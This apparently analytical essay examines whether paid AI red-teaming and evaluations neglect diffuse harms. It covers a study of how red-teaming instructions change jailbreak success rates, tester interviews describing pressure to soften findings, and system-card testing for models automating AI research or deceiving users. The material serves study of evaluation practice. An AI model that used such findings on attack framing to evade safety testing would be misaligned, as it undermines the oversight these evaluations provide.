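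Developers can offer testers early access as well as money. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that outside testers often have research or business interests and may benefit from seeing a model early. They treat this mainly as unfair to those who weren't invited. It also supports Bak-Coleman's point that evaluators may hope for future access, though nobody has measured the effect of that hope.

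A law that requires audits may still leave developers to hire their own auditors. According to GovAI, the Illinois law SB 315 requires large frontier developers to retain a third party every year for an independent audit of their compliance. The legislature, rather than the developer, sets the question the audit must answer.

### Who picks the areas of testing

OpenAI's framework for managing severe risks lets the company decide whether some outside tests happen. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's promise to work with third parties "when available and feasible" if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing of the capabilities it tracks. An internal safety advisory group can also ask for more testing. The review scored the framework at 25% for having outsiders replicate evaluations, because OpenAI had not committed to doing this routinely.

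Ahmad and colleagues, who described OpenAI's practice from the inside, report that the company's internal teams generally make the first decisions about which areas to test. This is sensible enough, since these teams have seen the early results, know how the model was developed and can guess which new abilities it will have. They also consider past trouble with the company's content policies and the ways people are likely to use the product. Outside testers may then narrow the list of areas or add to it.

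This is a company's account of itself, so it is better evidence of who holds the power than of how they use it. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act alone or seek power. For DALL-E 3, which makes images, it put more weight on misinformation and on biased portrayals of people. Both harm the wider public, but they would also embarrass the developer, so the DALL-E 3 example doesn't show whether OpenAI was concerned for the public or for its own reputation.

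How a developer phrases an area also matters. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that each area should start with a hypothesis about who or what poses a risk, and to whom. Taken seriously, that would include risks to people who never use the product, but their sample questions are narrower. On elections, for instance, they ask how a model might help produce campaign material or choose which voters to target. A tester can answer that in an afternoon, but can't find out in that time whether years of such material would change how people vote.

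OpenAI sometimes gives testers open-ended instructions, and this has turned up problems its staff may not have thought to list. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model occasionally imitated the user's voice when replying, and OpenAI then built safeguards against this. Open-ended instructions therefore address some of the criticism of narrow scopes. But testers could hear the imitation within a single conversation, whereas a gradual loss of skill would not be apparent that quickly.

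The developer also chooses which version of a model the testers see. Ahmad and colleagues explain that an early version shows what the model can do before the company adds safety measures, while a finished product shows what users will encounter. Either choice can be reasonable, but later changes may make findings from an early version obsolete, and tests of a product already on sale come too late to affect its release. A developer could dismiss, sometimes correctly, an unwelcome finding from an early version as out of date.

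### What the instructions ask for

Someone has to turn a scope into instructions before a red team can work from it. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such instructions affect the results. The framing effect is a finding from psychology that people answer the same question differently depending on its wording.

Researchers reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 carried out by people and 190 automated, and identified 13 ways in which the instructions varied. One exercise asked people to make the AI behave badly, while another named a single area of risk and divided it into categories. Instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words, and the time allowed ranged from half an hour to two weeks. Some instructions defined harm in detail, while others never explained what would count. Two teams could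 therefore test the same system for the same class of harm under almost entirely different instructions.

Feffer and colleagues then ran an experiment with an AI model as the tester. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A model rewrote each set to target each of three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, from the general category down to one specific harm. That gave 45 sets. The tester produced 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five target models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results. Another model judged whether each attack had worked.

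| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that worked |
|---|---|
| Named only the general kind of harm | 18.3% |
| Named a narrower category | 16.1% |
| Named one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| Gave no examples | 14.4% |
| Gave examples | 21.7% |
| Gave no definition of harm | 18.7% |
| Defined harm | 15.1% |

The results for definitions are a little unsettling. A client's lawyer might ask for a precise definition of psychological harm to make clear what the contract covers. If the averages in the experiment carried over, 1,000 attacks would then produce about 151 successes instead of 187, and the client would receive a more reassuring report without having asked for one.

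This part of the evidence is only a correlation. The researchers deliberately assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail, but definitions and examples came with the original five sets of instructions. Anything else that distinguished those sets could explain some of the difference. A definition may also have made the AI models more likely to refuse, and human testers might not react the same way.

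Naming a specific harm instead of a general category lowered the success rate for physical harm from 14.6% to 12.5%, probably because models have the strongest safeguards against the best-known dangers. For autonomy, the rate fell from 19.2% to 15.3%. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the middle level of specificity, then rose to 22.7% when the instructions named one harm. A client that wants to know about a particular psychological harm might therefore do well to name it. However, the experiment counted harmful replies, so it didn't measure effects on users such as growing isolation.

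The kind of harm testers were told to look for affected their success nearly as much as which AI system they were testing, though both effects were moderate. In the statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. From a starting success rate of 17%, changing the harm would move the rate to about 20%, and changing the target model would move it to about 21%. The main patterns held when the researchers used a leading commercial model as the attacker and, separately, as a target.

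Feffer and colleagues conclude that risk coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery". The claim is very plausible, but their experiment supports it only indirectly. It measured how often attacks worked within the area named in the instructions, and didn't count the harms outside that area that a tester with freer instructions would have found. It also didn't vary who paid. Their review includes payment among its 13 dimensions, ranging from fixed fees and prize money to appeals to help with AI safety, but the experiment used AI testers, which don't depend on clients for income. The study shows that whoever writes the instructions can change the results, even by accident, but it doesn't test whether clients write them to serve their own interests.

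Readers of published reports often can't judge this. Some exercises in the review kept their instructions private to prevent misuse, and other reports mentioned red teaming without describing the instructions.

### Pressure while the work is going on

*Organization Matters* provides the closest look at testers' working lives, through interviews with 17 people in China who worked on red teaming or closely related tasks. Only two came from firms that test other companies' systems, and most of the rest were in-house staff or university researchers. The participants' average age was 26, and more than half had been red teaming for under a year. The interviews help show what can happen, but they are a poor guide to how often it does.

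Two interviewees said that what they tested depended on a client's needs or on tasks set within their organisation. One job mentioned was checking whether a client's social media chatbot would spread misinformation, so that job's scope also included a harm to the public.

Other scopes were mechanical. An in-house tester at a social media platform worked in a team of four that divided up a list of keywords. The team discussed only the list and had no broader goal to talk about. An outside expert working on a government chatbot received four or five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. Government agencies and companies that monitor public opinion had compiled the terms.

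These lists don't fit the payment view neatly. One tester worked in-house and the other for a government project, so no commercial client paid for either assessment. Both checked for what an authority or an employer had already forbidden. The lists also fit the explanation that testers prefer what they can measure, since anyone can see whether a banned word has appeared.

An engineer at an online retailer said that regulators were unlikely to single the company out, so it would try to be the "second least" compliant in its industry. The company would have little reason to look for harms that no regulator had named, whether it tested its own system or paid someone else to test it.

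The two people from outside testing firms gave the most direct accounts of softening. One recalled that on the fifth day of testing, the boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid a lot of trouble later. The tester also described being warned not to be too harsh. In a government project this tester worked on, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers.

The other had tested weather prediction software. The team interfered with sensors connected to the system and generated false reports of disasters. Leaders were amused at first and thought the fake reports might work as publicity. Later they became furious and ordered the attacks to stop, and various leaders began hinting to the testers that their approach could not continue. The tester said the defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

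It isn't clear whether these bosses and leaders worked for the client or for the testing firm. Either would be bad for the people relying on the software, but only the first would be direct pressure from a client. If they worked for the testing firm, they might still have wanted to keep a customer happy.

The weather case also fits poorly with the simplest version of the payment view. If strangers can interfere with a forecasting system, the client should want to know before an attacker finds the flaw. Yet the testers met resistance, apparently because the flaw lay deep in the design and the product was nearly finished. How unwelcome a finding is late in development may therefore depend more on the cost of fixing the flaw than on who the flaw would harm. If so, softening would affect findings about data leaks as well as those about diffuse harms.

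In-house testers described similar friction. One, who worked on an app for trying on clothes and make-up, mentioned a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. Early results fell short of Apple's standard for release in the App Store, which put the team under a lot of pressure. Because the standard came from outside the company, the findings were hard to dismiss, but no comparable gatekeeper checks for the slow harms.

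There was one small sign that outside firms can look further, to lasting effects on people. The tester who had been told to go easy also described a survey of users, which found that older people who received false information from an AI system were unlikely to trust the technology again. Someone at or near a commercial testing firm had asked about this effect, which would also make the client lose customers.

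Many interviewees struggled to say whom their work protected. One named people easily taken in by misinformation, another named teenagers, and a third said only the consumers of the company's own platform. None of these answers covers a worker displaced by a system that somebody else uses.

### How findings get their ratings

Security testing already has methods for rating severity, and they were designed with the system's owner in mind. OWASP's general method for rating software risks, which predates its guidance on AI, lists four kinds of business impact: financial damage, reputational damage, non-compliance and privacy violations. The first three mostly cover what happens to the organisation, while the privacy rating also accounts for other people because it rises with the number whose data could leak. OWASP advises testers to use business impact rather than technical impact when they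 have good information about the business.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used scale for software flaws, works differently but has a similar result. Its basic score depends on whether a flaw exposes information, allows someone to alter it or makes a system unavailable. A flaw that does none of these scores zero. A chatbot that slowly erodes its users' ability to write would therefore score zero, because that harm involves no leaked or altered data and no outage.

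Nobody designed these scales for diffuse harms. OWASP invites organisations to adapt its factors, and firms that test AI have built their own scales, as PRISM Eval did for Changi Airport's chatbot. There seem to be no public figures on how often AI testers use the older scales. The scales therefore show how a tester could give a diffuse harm a low rating by following the normal procedure, but not that this happens.

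OpenAI's outside testers usually rate each finding's risk, for example as low, medium or high, and may note how they chose the rating. Ahmad and colleagues explain that staff then work out which examples fall under an existing company policy and whether they break it. If no policy applies, the company has to decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. Ahmad and colleagues accept that outside testers and the company may disagree about what is safe or acceptable.

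A finding that no policy covers could easily stall at this step. That would look like an administrative decision, and it might be one. But the same step can also add to the harms a company tests for. OpenAI turned some of its outside testers' findings on DALL-E 3, including misleading images and pictures of self-harm, into automated tests that it could repeat. Without records of the findings that staff set aside, outsiders can't tell whether findings more often stall at this step or lead to new tests.

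The words used for a finding may matter before anyone rates it. In *Organization Matters*, a product manager for an educational AI system said the team usually called misleading content for schoolchildren "not good" instead of "harmful". The manager wanted red teams to look for such content and was arguing for a broader definition of harm. Still, an engineer would probably respond faster to a finding labeled "harmful".

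### What lawyers leave out of writing

In American law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer from disclosure in court, and a related rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Companies that suffer a data breach often have their lawyers hire the technical investigators, hoping that the investigators' work will be protected too.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than 60 people involved in responding to breaches. Lawyers often told investigators to leave recommendations out of their reports, and sometimes to write no report at all. They also restricted who inside the company could read the conclusions. The client's engineers might therefore never receive written advice on how to prevent the next breach. The interviews concern conventional cybersecurity, and investigations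 carried out after a breach.

Some law firms now advise companies to run AI red teaming through their lawyers as well, but there is no public count of how many follow this advice. Involving lawyers does not guarantee legal privilege. In 2020 an American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on a data breach, partly because the bank would have wanted a similar report for business reasons anyway. The same objection would apply to a routine red team exercise before a launch.

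Legal privilege probably doesn't favour client-borne harms as the payment view would predict. Lawyers worry most about findings that could lose a lawsuit, so a finding of skewed hiring advice is more likely to vanish from the written record than a finding of lost writing skills, which nobody can sue over. Privilege may also allow tests for some harms that would otherwise go untested. A client that avoids ordinary audits because it fears finding a problem it would have to fix might agree to a confidential test through its lawyers. The client might then fix the problem, though the public would learn nothing from the test.

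### What reaches the public

Finally, a risk can drop out when the developer decides what to publish. OpenAI's outside assessors, for example, generally need the company's approval before they publish.

A right of review lets a developer correct a mistake, protect a trade secret or remove an embarrassing paragraph, and outsiders can't tell which it has done. Reports by METR and Apollo Research show that critical work can survive review, but not what those reports contained beforehand or how many others were never published. The contract terms on review are documented, but their effect on the findings is debatable.

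In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and 2025, on how fully they disclosed nine items about the circumstances of the evaluation. A report received 2 points for covering an item thoroughly, 1 for covering it minimally and 0 for omitting it. Limitations had the highest average score, 1.30, followed by what the evaluation covered, at 1.25. The lowest average, 0.15, was for what they call integrity, which includes how the assessors were chosen and who paid them.

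That average means three of the 20 reports scored one point and the other 17 scored none. The three reports that earned a point mostly described contracts with people who had taken tests for comparison with the AI, not contracts with the assessors. Thirteen of the reports came from developers, who may have thought it too obvious to mention who selected the assessors. But none of the seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes scored a point.

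The scores measure only what a report discloses, so a zero doesn't show that anyone hid a fee. An evaluator that took no money would also get a zero if it didn't say so. Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts, and one who writes such reports said that authors leave out how evaluators were selected because they are short of time or think the technical details are enough. With so few points on the scale and only 20 reports, small differences between items mean little, but the gap between 0.15 and 1.25 is hard to dismiss.

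This omission matters for the whole dispute because researchers can't compare reports by payer if the reports don't name one. The reports also described what was tested much better than the terms of the testing. A reader could often learn that an evaluation covered cybersecurity, but not whether the assessor had wanted to cover something else and been refused.

Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers have benefited from somewhat frightening results, which make their models look powerful, and that they can promote such results through the access they give evaluators and the findings they feature in system cards. This is a commentator's argument, unsupported by measurements. If it is right, publication could favour alarming harms over dull ones as much as it favours good news over bad. For example, a finding that a model might help with a cyberattack could be more likely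 to appear than a finding that it had made its users slightly worse at arithmetic, because only the first makes the model look powerful.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* found that developers' own reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial. This is consistent with developers giving slow social harms little space, but several of the earlier steps could have produced the same result.

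### Whether scoping out or softening has the better evidence

In AI, the evidence for scoping out is stronger. OpenAI's staff have described making the first choice of what to test, clients in Singapore set their own priorities, and testers in China worked from lists that someone else had written. They all regarded this as the normal way to organise the work, which makes their accounts easier to believe. The experiment by Feffer and colleagues also measured an effect of instructions on results, though it provides no evidence about clients.

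These sources show that clients and employers can leave a harm out, but they seldom show why. The client may have had little to lose by ignoring the harm, it may have been impossible to test in two weeks, or nobody may have thought of it.

There is much less evidence that findings are softened. Two testers reported pressure to go easier, but neither account includes both a draft and a final report to compare. Severity scales, privilege and publication review all create opportunities to tone down a finding, though that is not evidence that anyone has done so. Softening would leave little public trace even if it were common. A contract may list the harms it covers, but a client is unlikely to publish the findings it asked a tester to delete. The false readings in Gujarat came to light only because someone measured the same chimneys again.

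The order to stop testing the weather software doesn't fit cleanly into either category. The testers had already found a serious flaw, so any attempt to play it down would have been softening. Stopping the attacks also prevented them from finding any further flaws, which amounts to changing the scope partway through. A client that dislikes the first week's results can narrow the second week's work without changing any ratings.

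The relative size of the two problems matters, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 100 paid assessments examine chatbots that make some users dependent. Ninety leave dependence out of the scope. The other ten test for it and eight detect it, but clients get half of those findings softened until nobody would notice them, leaving four clear warnings. Ending all softening would raise the number to eight. Including dependence in every scope, with the same rates of detection and softening, would raise it to 40.

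The comparison would reverse if clients softened 19 of every 20 findings. Ending softening would still give eight warnings, while widening every scope would give only four. The comparison also assumes, generously, that testers who look for dependence detect it 80% of the time. If a two-week test detected it only one time in ten, including dependence in every scope would produce ten findings, and five clear warnings after softening.

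## Which harms published AI evaluations cover

Outsiders can seldom trace a risk from the contract to the published report, but they can count the harms that appear in published reports. If companies choose what to test and publish based on their own interests, harms that could embarrass them should get much more attention than harms to third parties.

For some social harms, the count supports the idea that paid assessments neglect distant harms. Developers write more about toxic replies than about carbon emissions or the pay of the people who label their data. But they also invite outsiders to look for catastrophes that may be years away, so the idea probably doesn't hold for all distant harms.

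### Seven social impacts

The largest count, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, covers 186 reports that developers published alongside new models between 2018 and September 2025. It also covers 248 sources that appeared after a model's release, mostly academic papers and public leaderboards. Outsiders alone produced 211 of these 248 sources.

The researchers scored each release report from 0 to 3 on seven kinds of social impact. A report that ignored the subject got 0, and one that said something like "we check for bias" got 1. A report that gave a result on a named test got 2. A report got 3 if it explained the test well enough for a reader to understand the result and put it in context. For environmental impact and financial cost, a developer could get a 1 just by naming its chips or the running time, since a reader could use these to estimate both.

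| Impact | What a report might cover | Companies' average | Universities' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | Harmful associations with a group of people | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Sensitive content | Hate speech, targeted violence, culturally offensive images | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Unequal performance | Worse results for some languages or accents | 0.70 | 1.62 |
| Environmental costs | Electricity use and carbon emissions | 0.59 | 1.50 |
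| Privacy | Leaks of personal data from the training material | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Financial costs | Computing and infrastructure | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Data and moderation labour | Pay and conditions of people who label data or review harmful content | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The average company report scored about four of a possible 21 points. Sensitive content scored highest across all 186 reports, yet half of them did not cover it. Only 15 mentioned labour.

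The scores measure disclosure, so a developer could get a 3 for describing a bad test in full. They seem fairly reliable, since two people scoring the same item separately agreed exactly 85% of the time and were within one point 96% of the time.

Companies score twice as high as universities on bias, but this is weak evidence against the view that commercial developers neglect harms to the public. The university average is based on eight reports, and all of their points for bias came from one project, BigScience. AI companies also have selfish reasons to test for bias, because it has embarrassed them in public.

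Google averaged 1.30 across the seven categories, OpenAI 0.74, Anthropic 0.51 and the French developer Mistral 0.32. All four sell AI, so the profit motive can't explain why Google discloses four times as much as Mistral. Government-run developers, which don't face the same commercial pressure, had the lowest average of any sector, 0.36.

### Developers and outsiders

Across all seven categories, the developers' own evaluations averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The developers' average apparently includes some post-release reports, which tended to be more thorough. There is a real gap, but it is much smaller than the difference between these two averages.

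The researchers found the outside evaluations by searching for each of the seven impacts, using words such as "toxic", "fairness" and "carbon". These papers were in the data because they had evaluated one of the impacts. Release reports were included because a developer had released a model, and they scored zero for every impact they left out.

An academic paper that examined only bias, and did so perfectly, would get 3 for bias and 0 for each of the other six subjects if it were scored like a release report. Its average would be about 0.43, lower than the average company report's. Outside evaluations can only have reached 2.64 because nobody marked them down for subjects they didn't cover.

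The researchers also kept only the peer-reviewed papers among the outside studies they found this way. Reviewers expect authors to explain their methods, and the scale rewards such explanations, so these papers are likely to score higher than press releases.

After statistical adjustment for the year, the type of organisation and the openness of the AI model, developers' own evaluations were still much less detailed than outside ones in six of the seven categories. In those six, the odds of a developer's report reaching a higher score were between about a ninth and a hundredth of the odds for an outside report. But this kind of adjustment cannot correct for how the researchers found their sources.

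Developers also give little detail about tests unrelated to social harm. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 100,000 published results from 635 benchmarks, many of them ordinary tests of mathematics or programming. They checked whether each report gave the settings needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt. Where they could pair a developer's report with an outsider's, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of these fields and developers 0.0%. A company has good reason to promote its model's mathematical ability, so thin reporting on bias may partly reflect a general habit of giving scores without methods. Several researchers worked on both studies, so the second isn't an independent check on the first.

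Most of the outside evaluators in the social impact study had no client. They were academics who picked a topic and, usually, a famous model, most often an American one, followed by Chinese ones. The study left out joint work by developers and evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research because that work dealt with subjects such as biological weapons. The study therefore compares developers' accounts of their own products with research that no client commissioned, and it includes almost none of the client-paid outside assessments that the dispute is about.

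It is still relevant to them because a company that doesn't think about a harm when testing its own model probably won't ask a contractor to look for it.

### Why toxic output gets the most attention

The researchers also interviewed ten people about why the gaps exist. Five worked at companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation.

An evaluator at a university said that companies were "worried about reputational harm" and concentrated on toxic output because their risk management already covered it. Bias and unequal performance were less tied to a company's reputation. This pattern would be expected if client payment shapes which risks red teams report, although the evaluator was describing companies as an outsider.

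An interviewee who designs models at a company was more direct, saying that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." The interviewee added that bias received reasonable consideration but wasn't a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay."

An interviewee at a start-up gave a different reason, saying that sensitive content gets attention because people know more about it and because it is easier to define and measure once the tester has chosen a cultural background. The interviewee called the other categories "fairly nebulous and hard to measure."

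Both explanations may well be right about toxicity. A tester can recognise a racist reply in seconds, and a newspaper can print it. Sensitive content is therefore a poor case for separating the effect of a company's interests from the effect of measurement difficulty.

The interviews are also weaker evidence than the quotations suggest. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own contacts and those contacts' recommendations, and showed them charts of the gaps before asking for an explanation. The interview guide's question about barriers listed legal risk and harm to a company's reputation as examples. Someone who has just seen those charts and heard a list of possible motives is quite likely to pick one of those motives. The remark about business metrics is still useful because it describes a rule for deciding which evaluations to run, which goes well beyond the prompts.

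Privacy fits this pattern less well. A data leak is the standard example of a harm that a client would pay to discover, yet companies scored only 0.30 on privacy, lower than on the environment. The researchers attribute this to a lack of reliable methods. Part of the explanation could also be that companies test for leaks but don't publish the results, because describing how a model leaks personal data would help attackers and lawyers for people whose data had leaked.

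Published reports are generally an unreliable guide to what companies test, because a company may want to know about problems that could hurt it without wanting anyone else to know. Companies seldom have reason to hide results on toxic output, since a low rate of toxic replies is good advertising, but they often have reason to hide leaks. They may therefore test heavily for privacy problems without publishing much about them, and the same could be true of other harms that cost the client money.

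### The people who do the labelling

Data and moderation labour has the lowest score. Developers pay people, often through contractors in poorer countries, to label training data and sort through violent or sexual material. The harm falls on a fairly small group of workers who may never use the finished product.

The study attributes some of the silence to a lack of reliable methods. That seems too generous to developers. A company could start by stating how many people did the work, in which countries and for what pay, which requires no new methods. The study also lists existing standards for judging such work, including one from the Oxford Internet Institute. Developers that use contractors have a better excuse, because they may not have the figures, but they could ask the contractors for them.

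Outsiders can't fill this gap because they don't know who did the work unless the developer or a worker tells them. Third-party reports on the work were almost as scarce as developers' own. Researchers can, however, test a public chatbot for bias or toxic output without anyone's permission.

Red teaming adds to the same kind of labour. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that testers may have to imagine themselves as a racist or a sex trafficker and then read what the model produces. They compare this with social media moderation, where repeated exposure to disturbing material has led to post-traumatic stress disorder and lawsuits against employers. There is little research on how this work affects red teamers. A company reviewing assessment results would have no obvious reason to ask about these effects, and non-disclosure agreements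 can stop testers from raising them in public.

### The fall in environmental reporting

Environmental impacts offer a better test of the measurement explanation, because developers used to report them. The social impact study found a significant decline in this reporting after the third quarter of 2023, though yearly averages calculated from its quarterly figures change less regularly.

| Year of release | Reports | Environmental costs | Financial costs | Bias | Sensitive content |
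|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Environmental reporting fell furthest, while reporting on sensitive content, which companies have the clearest reputational reason to cover, held up best. An interviewee at a company said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies that didn't want to look bad reported nothing. Difficulty can't explain the drop in environmental reporting, because measuring electricity use did not become harder over these years.

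Emissions can still be hard to estimate. Another interviewee pointed out that they depend on where the data centre is, and that some computing providers won't reveal even the postcode. If training a model takes 10 million kilowatt-hours, it produces 4,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide on a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, but only 500 tonnes on a very clean grid that emits 0.05 kilograms. A developer that rents its computers may not know which figure is closer. It could still publish an estimate of the electricity used, and that alone would earn points on the scale.

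Two other explanations deserve more weight. The first is that the mix of developers changed. There were only 17 reports in 2022, so a few unusually open projects could have raised the average a lot. Many of the companies that joined later never reported much. The steepest drop came between 2022 and 2023, when the number of reports more than doubled, so the changing mix could account for a good part of that drop.

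The other possible explanation is commercial secrecy. Rivals can learn something about how a model was made from its chips and training time. These details count towards both the environmental and financial cost scores, so hiding them would lower both. From 2023 to 2025, financial cost scores fell by about 45% and environmental scores by about 60%. Secrecy probably explains a large share of the later decline in environmental scores, and embarrassment about pollution may explain some of the rest.

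Both motives are incentives, so the decline favours the incentive explanation over the measurement one. But neither quite matches the motive in the payment view, which holds that clients don't pay to learn about harms that fall on others. A developer already knows roughly how much electricity it uses, because it pays for that electricity directly or through its computing bill. When it leaves the figure out of a report, it withholds something it knows, which is closer to softening than to scoping out.

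Environmental reporting varies between companies. Meta averaged 2.75 out of 3 across eight releases, while Anthropic scored zero across nine. Meta runs its own data centres, which makes the figures easier to get, but so does Google, which averaged only 1.13. Environmental information about Google's Gemini 2.0 and one of Mistral's models came out between six and 18 months after release, when many customers had already chosen a model.

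Meta reported on bias in detail for its early language models, up to the second generation of Llama, but its most recent report in the study mentioned bias only vaguely. The researchers saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. These comparisons are some of the better evidence that priorities shifted, because each follows a single company and so isn't affected by a changing mix of developers. However, average scores for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the latest quarter, the third of 2025, though only 11 models came out in that time.

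### What outsiders test at the frontier

The seven categories omit the main risks examined in outside testing of the most capable models. System cards from autumn 2026 show what developers ask outside testers to examine.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, names METR as an outside tester. METR examined whether the model could automate AI research, which might let AI development accelerate beyond human control. Its findings agreed with Anthropic's judgement that the risk was low. The card's summary describes the cyberattack tests as internal, and Anthropic also used its own standard tests for user wellbeing and bias.

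Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again cited outside testing on automated AI research. The company's own tests covered mental health, child safety, election integrity and political even-handedness, among other subjects. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, followed the same pattern. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a METR report on the model's capabilities in the card's section on severe risks. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) mentions as background another METR assessment, published a few days before the release, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

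OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) similarly organises its assessment of severe risks around three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a long review of the card, discusses the same three near the start.

Developers do test for more ordinary harms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October, has sections on users under 18, medical questions and mental health, including tests in which a simulated user talks to the model. These sections cover harm to an individual during a conversation. Tests with simulated users can show that a model encourages someone in distress, but they can't measure whether a person becomes lonelier over the following year.

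Some of the developers' tests concern society as a whole. Anthropic measures how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. With reduced safety training, Opus 5.5 did better at this than its predecessor. Influence campaigns cause diffuse harm by damaging public debate. But the test, like cybersecurity tests, covers only cases where a hostile person gives the orders. It would not measure the damage that millions of well-meaning users might do to public debate by relying on the same few chatbots for their opinions.

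Five or six cards from two companies are a small sample, and counting subjects is a crude way to compare them. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) notes that developers often test different things, and may use different versions or settings even when they report the same benchmark. Still, the cards suggest that outside evaluators are most visible in tests for catastrophic risks and loss of control, while developers largely evaluate their own models for wellbeing and bias.

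This division has a decent practical reason. Testing whether an unreleased model can automate research takes rare skills and special access, so the developer has to invite someone to do it. Anyone can test a released chatbot for bias, as in the outside papers. The argument doesn't work for labour or electricity, where outsiders also depend on the developer for information and rarely get it.

### The complaint that red teams neglect the present

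In their essay, Gillespie and colleagues complain that plenty of red teaming focuses more on "ungrounded, existential risks" than on current, tangible problems. This is nearly the opposite of the claim that paid assessments neglect long-horizon harms.

The essay, by researchers at Microsoft Research, gives no count of red team exercises. The researchers say they drew on neither a particular empirical study nor inside information from Microsoft. They also say that nobody has a clear picture of the harms companies overlook, because outside researchers have little opportunity to study commercial red teams. Their complaint is best read as an informed impression of the field in 2024.

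The description of chemical and biological dangers as "ungrounded" is now hard to defend. In its September card, Anthropic judged that its own model, Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The complaint about priorities doesn't depend on that description, though, because a serious risk can still take up so much of the available testing that other serious risks get very little.

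The essay's comparison with social media suggests that evaluations may miss some harms for reasons unrelated to client payment. Early social media companies relied on their own employees to decide what was harmful. These employees were less varied than the users and often underestimated harms to women and marginalised groups. An AI company's staff could similarly focus on the dangers that worry people like themselves. Many people in AI worry about losing control of powerful systems, but few have had their pay for data labelling cut, so they may overlook harms of that kind.

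### Alarming results as publicity

Leicht argues that frightening results make a model look powerful, which suggests a less charitable explanation for the attention to catastrophic risk. A company that says it is close to building human-level AI benefits when an evaluator reports that its model can plan and scheme.

Journalists and social media also reward evaluators for showing that a model can do something dangerous. Leicht argues that such a finding makes almost as good a headline if the model does it in 1% of trials as in 50%. Evaluators get less attention for measuring how often a model does it in normal use, which is duller but often more useful work.

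Some of what developers published in autumn 2026 can be read as either a warning or an advertisement. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a public version with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Mythos, which has fewer restrictions and which approved organisations can apply for. Selling Mythos only to vetted customers also makes it sound powerful.

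But much of the same material is poor publicity. The card for Opus 5.5 reported that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in one set of tests, and that it had got worse at handling requests about surveillance. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents, and repeated the higher estimate in both September cards. Its safeguards also blocked some harmless requests, which annoys paying customers. Publicity may help explain which findings a company puts first, but it is a weak explanation for why the company tests at all.

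Leicht's criticism of the evaluations, written when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model, is also out of date in one respect. OpenAI's October 2026 update has sections on whether its models obey restrictions, respect warnings and avoid deceiving users. These tests measure how models tend to behave, as Leicht wanted more evaluations to do. A bad result would make a model look unreliable without making it look clever.

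If Leicht is even partly right, developers may test heavily for catastrophe because catastrophic harms affect their business, so the testing doesn't show that they care about society at their own expense. A theory in which bad results can either hurt a company or help it is hard to disprove. But the publicity argument makes at least one prediction that could prove false, which is that companies will give more space to failures that show a model's skill than to equally dangerous ones that show clumsiness. Nobody seems to have checked this.

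### Distant harms and gradual ones

Paid assessments do cover at least one long-horizon harm. Anthropic's cards cite outside testing most consistently for automated AI research, which is among the most distant and far-reaching risks that developers discuss. This risk would be a strange choice for a company that wanted to hear only about its own losses, since faster research would help the company as long as nothing went wrong.

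"Societal" is also too broad a label for the harms that published evaluations leave out, because developers test for some threats to society, such as biological weapons, influence campaigns and election interference.

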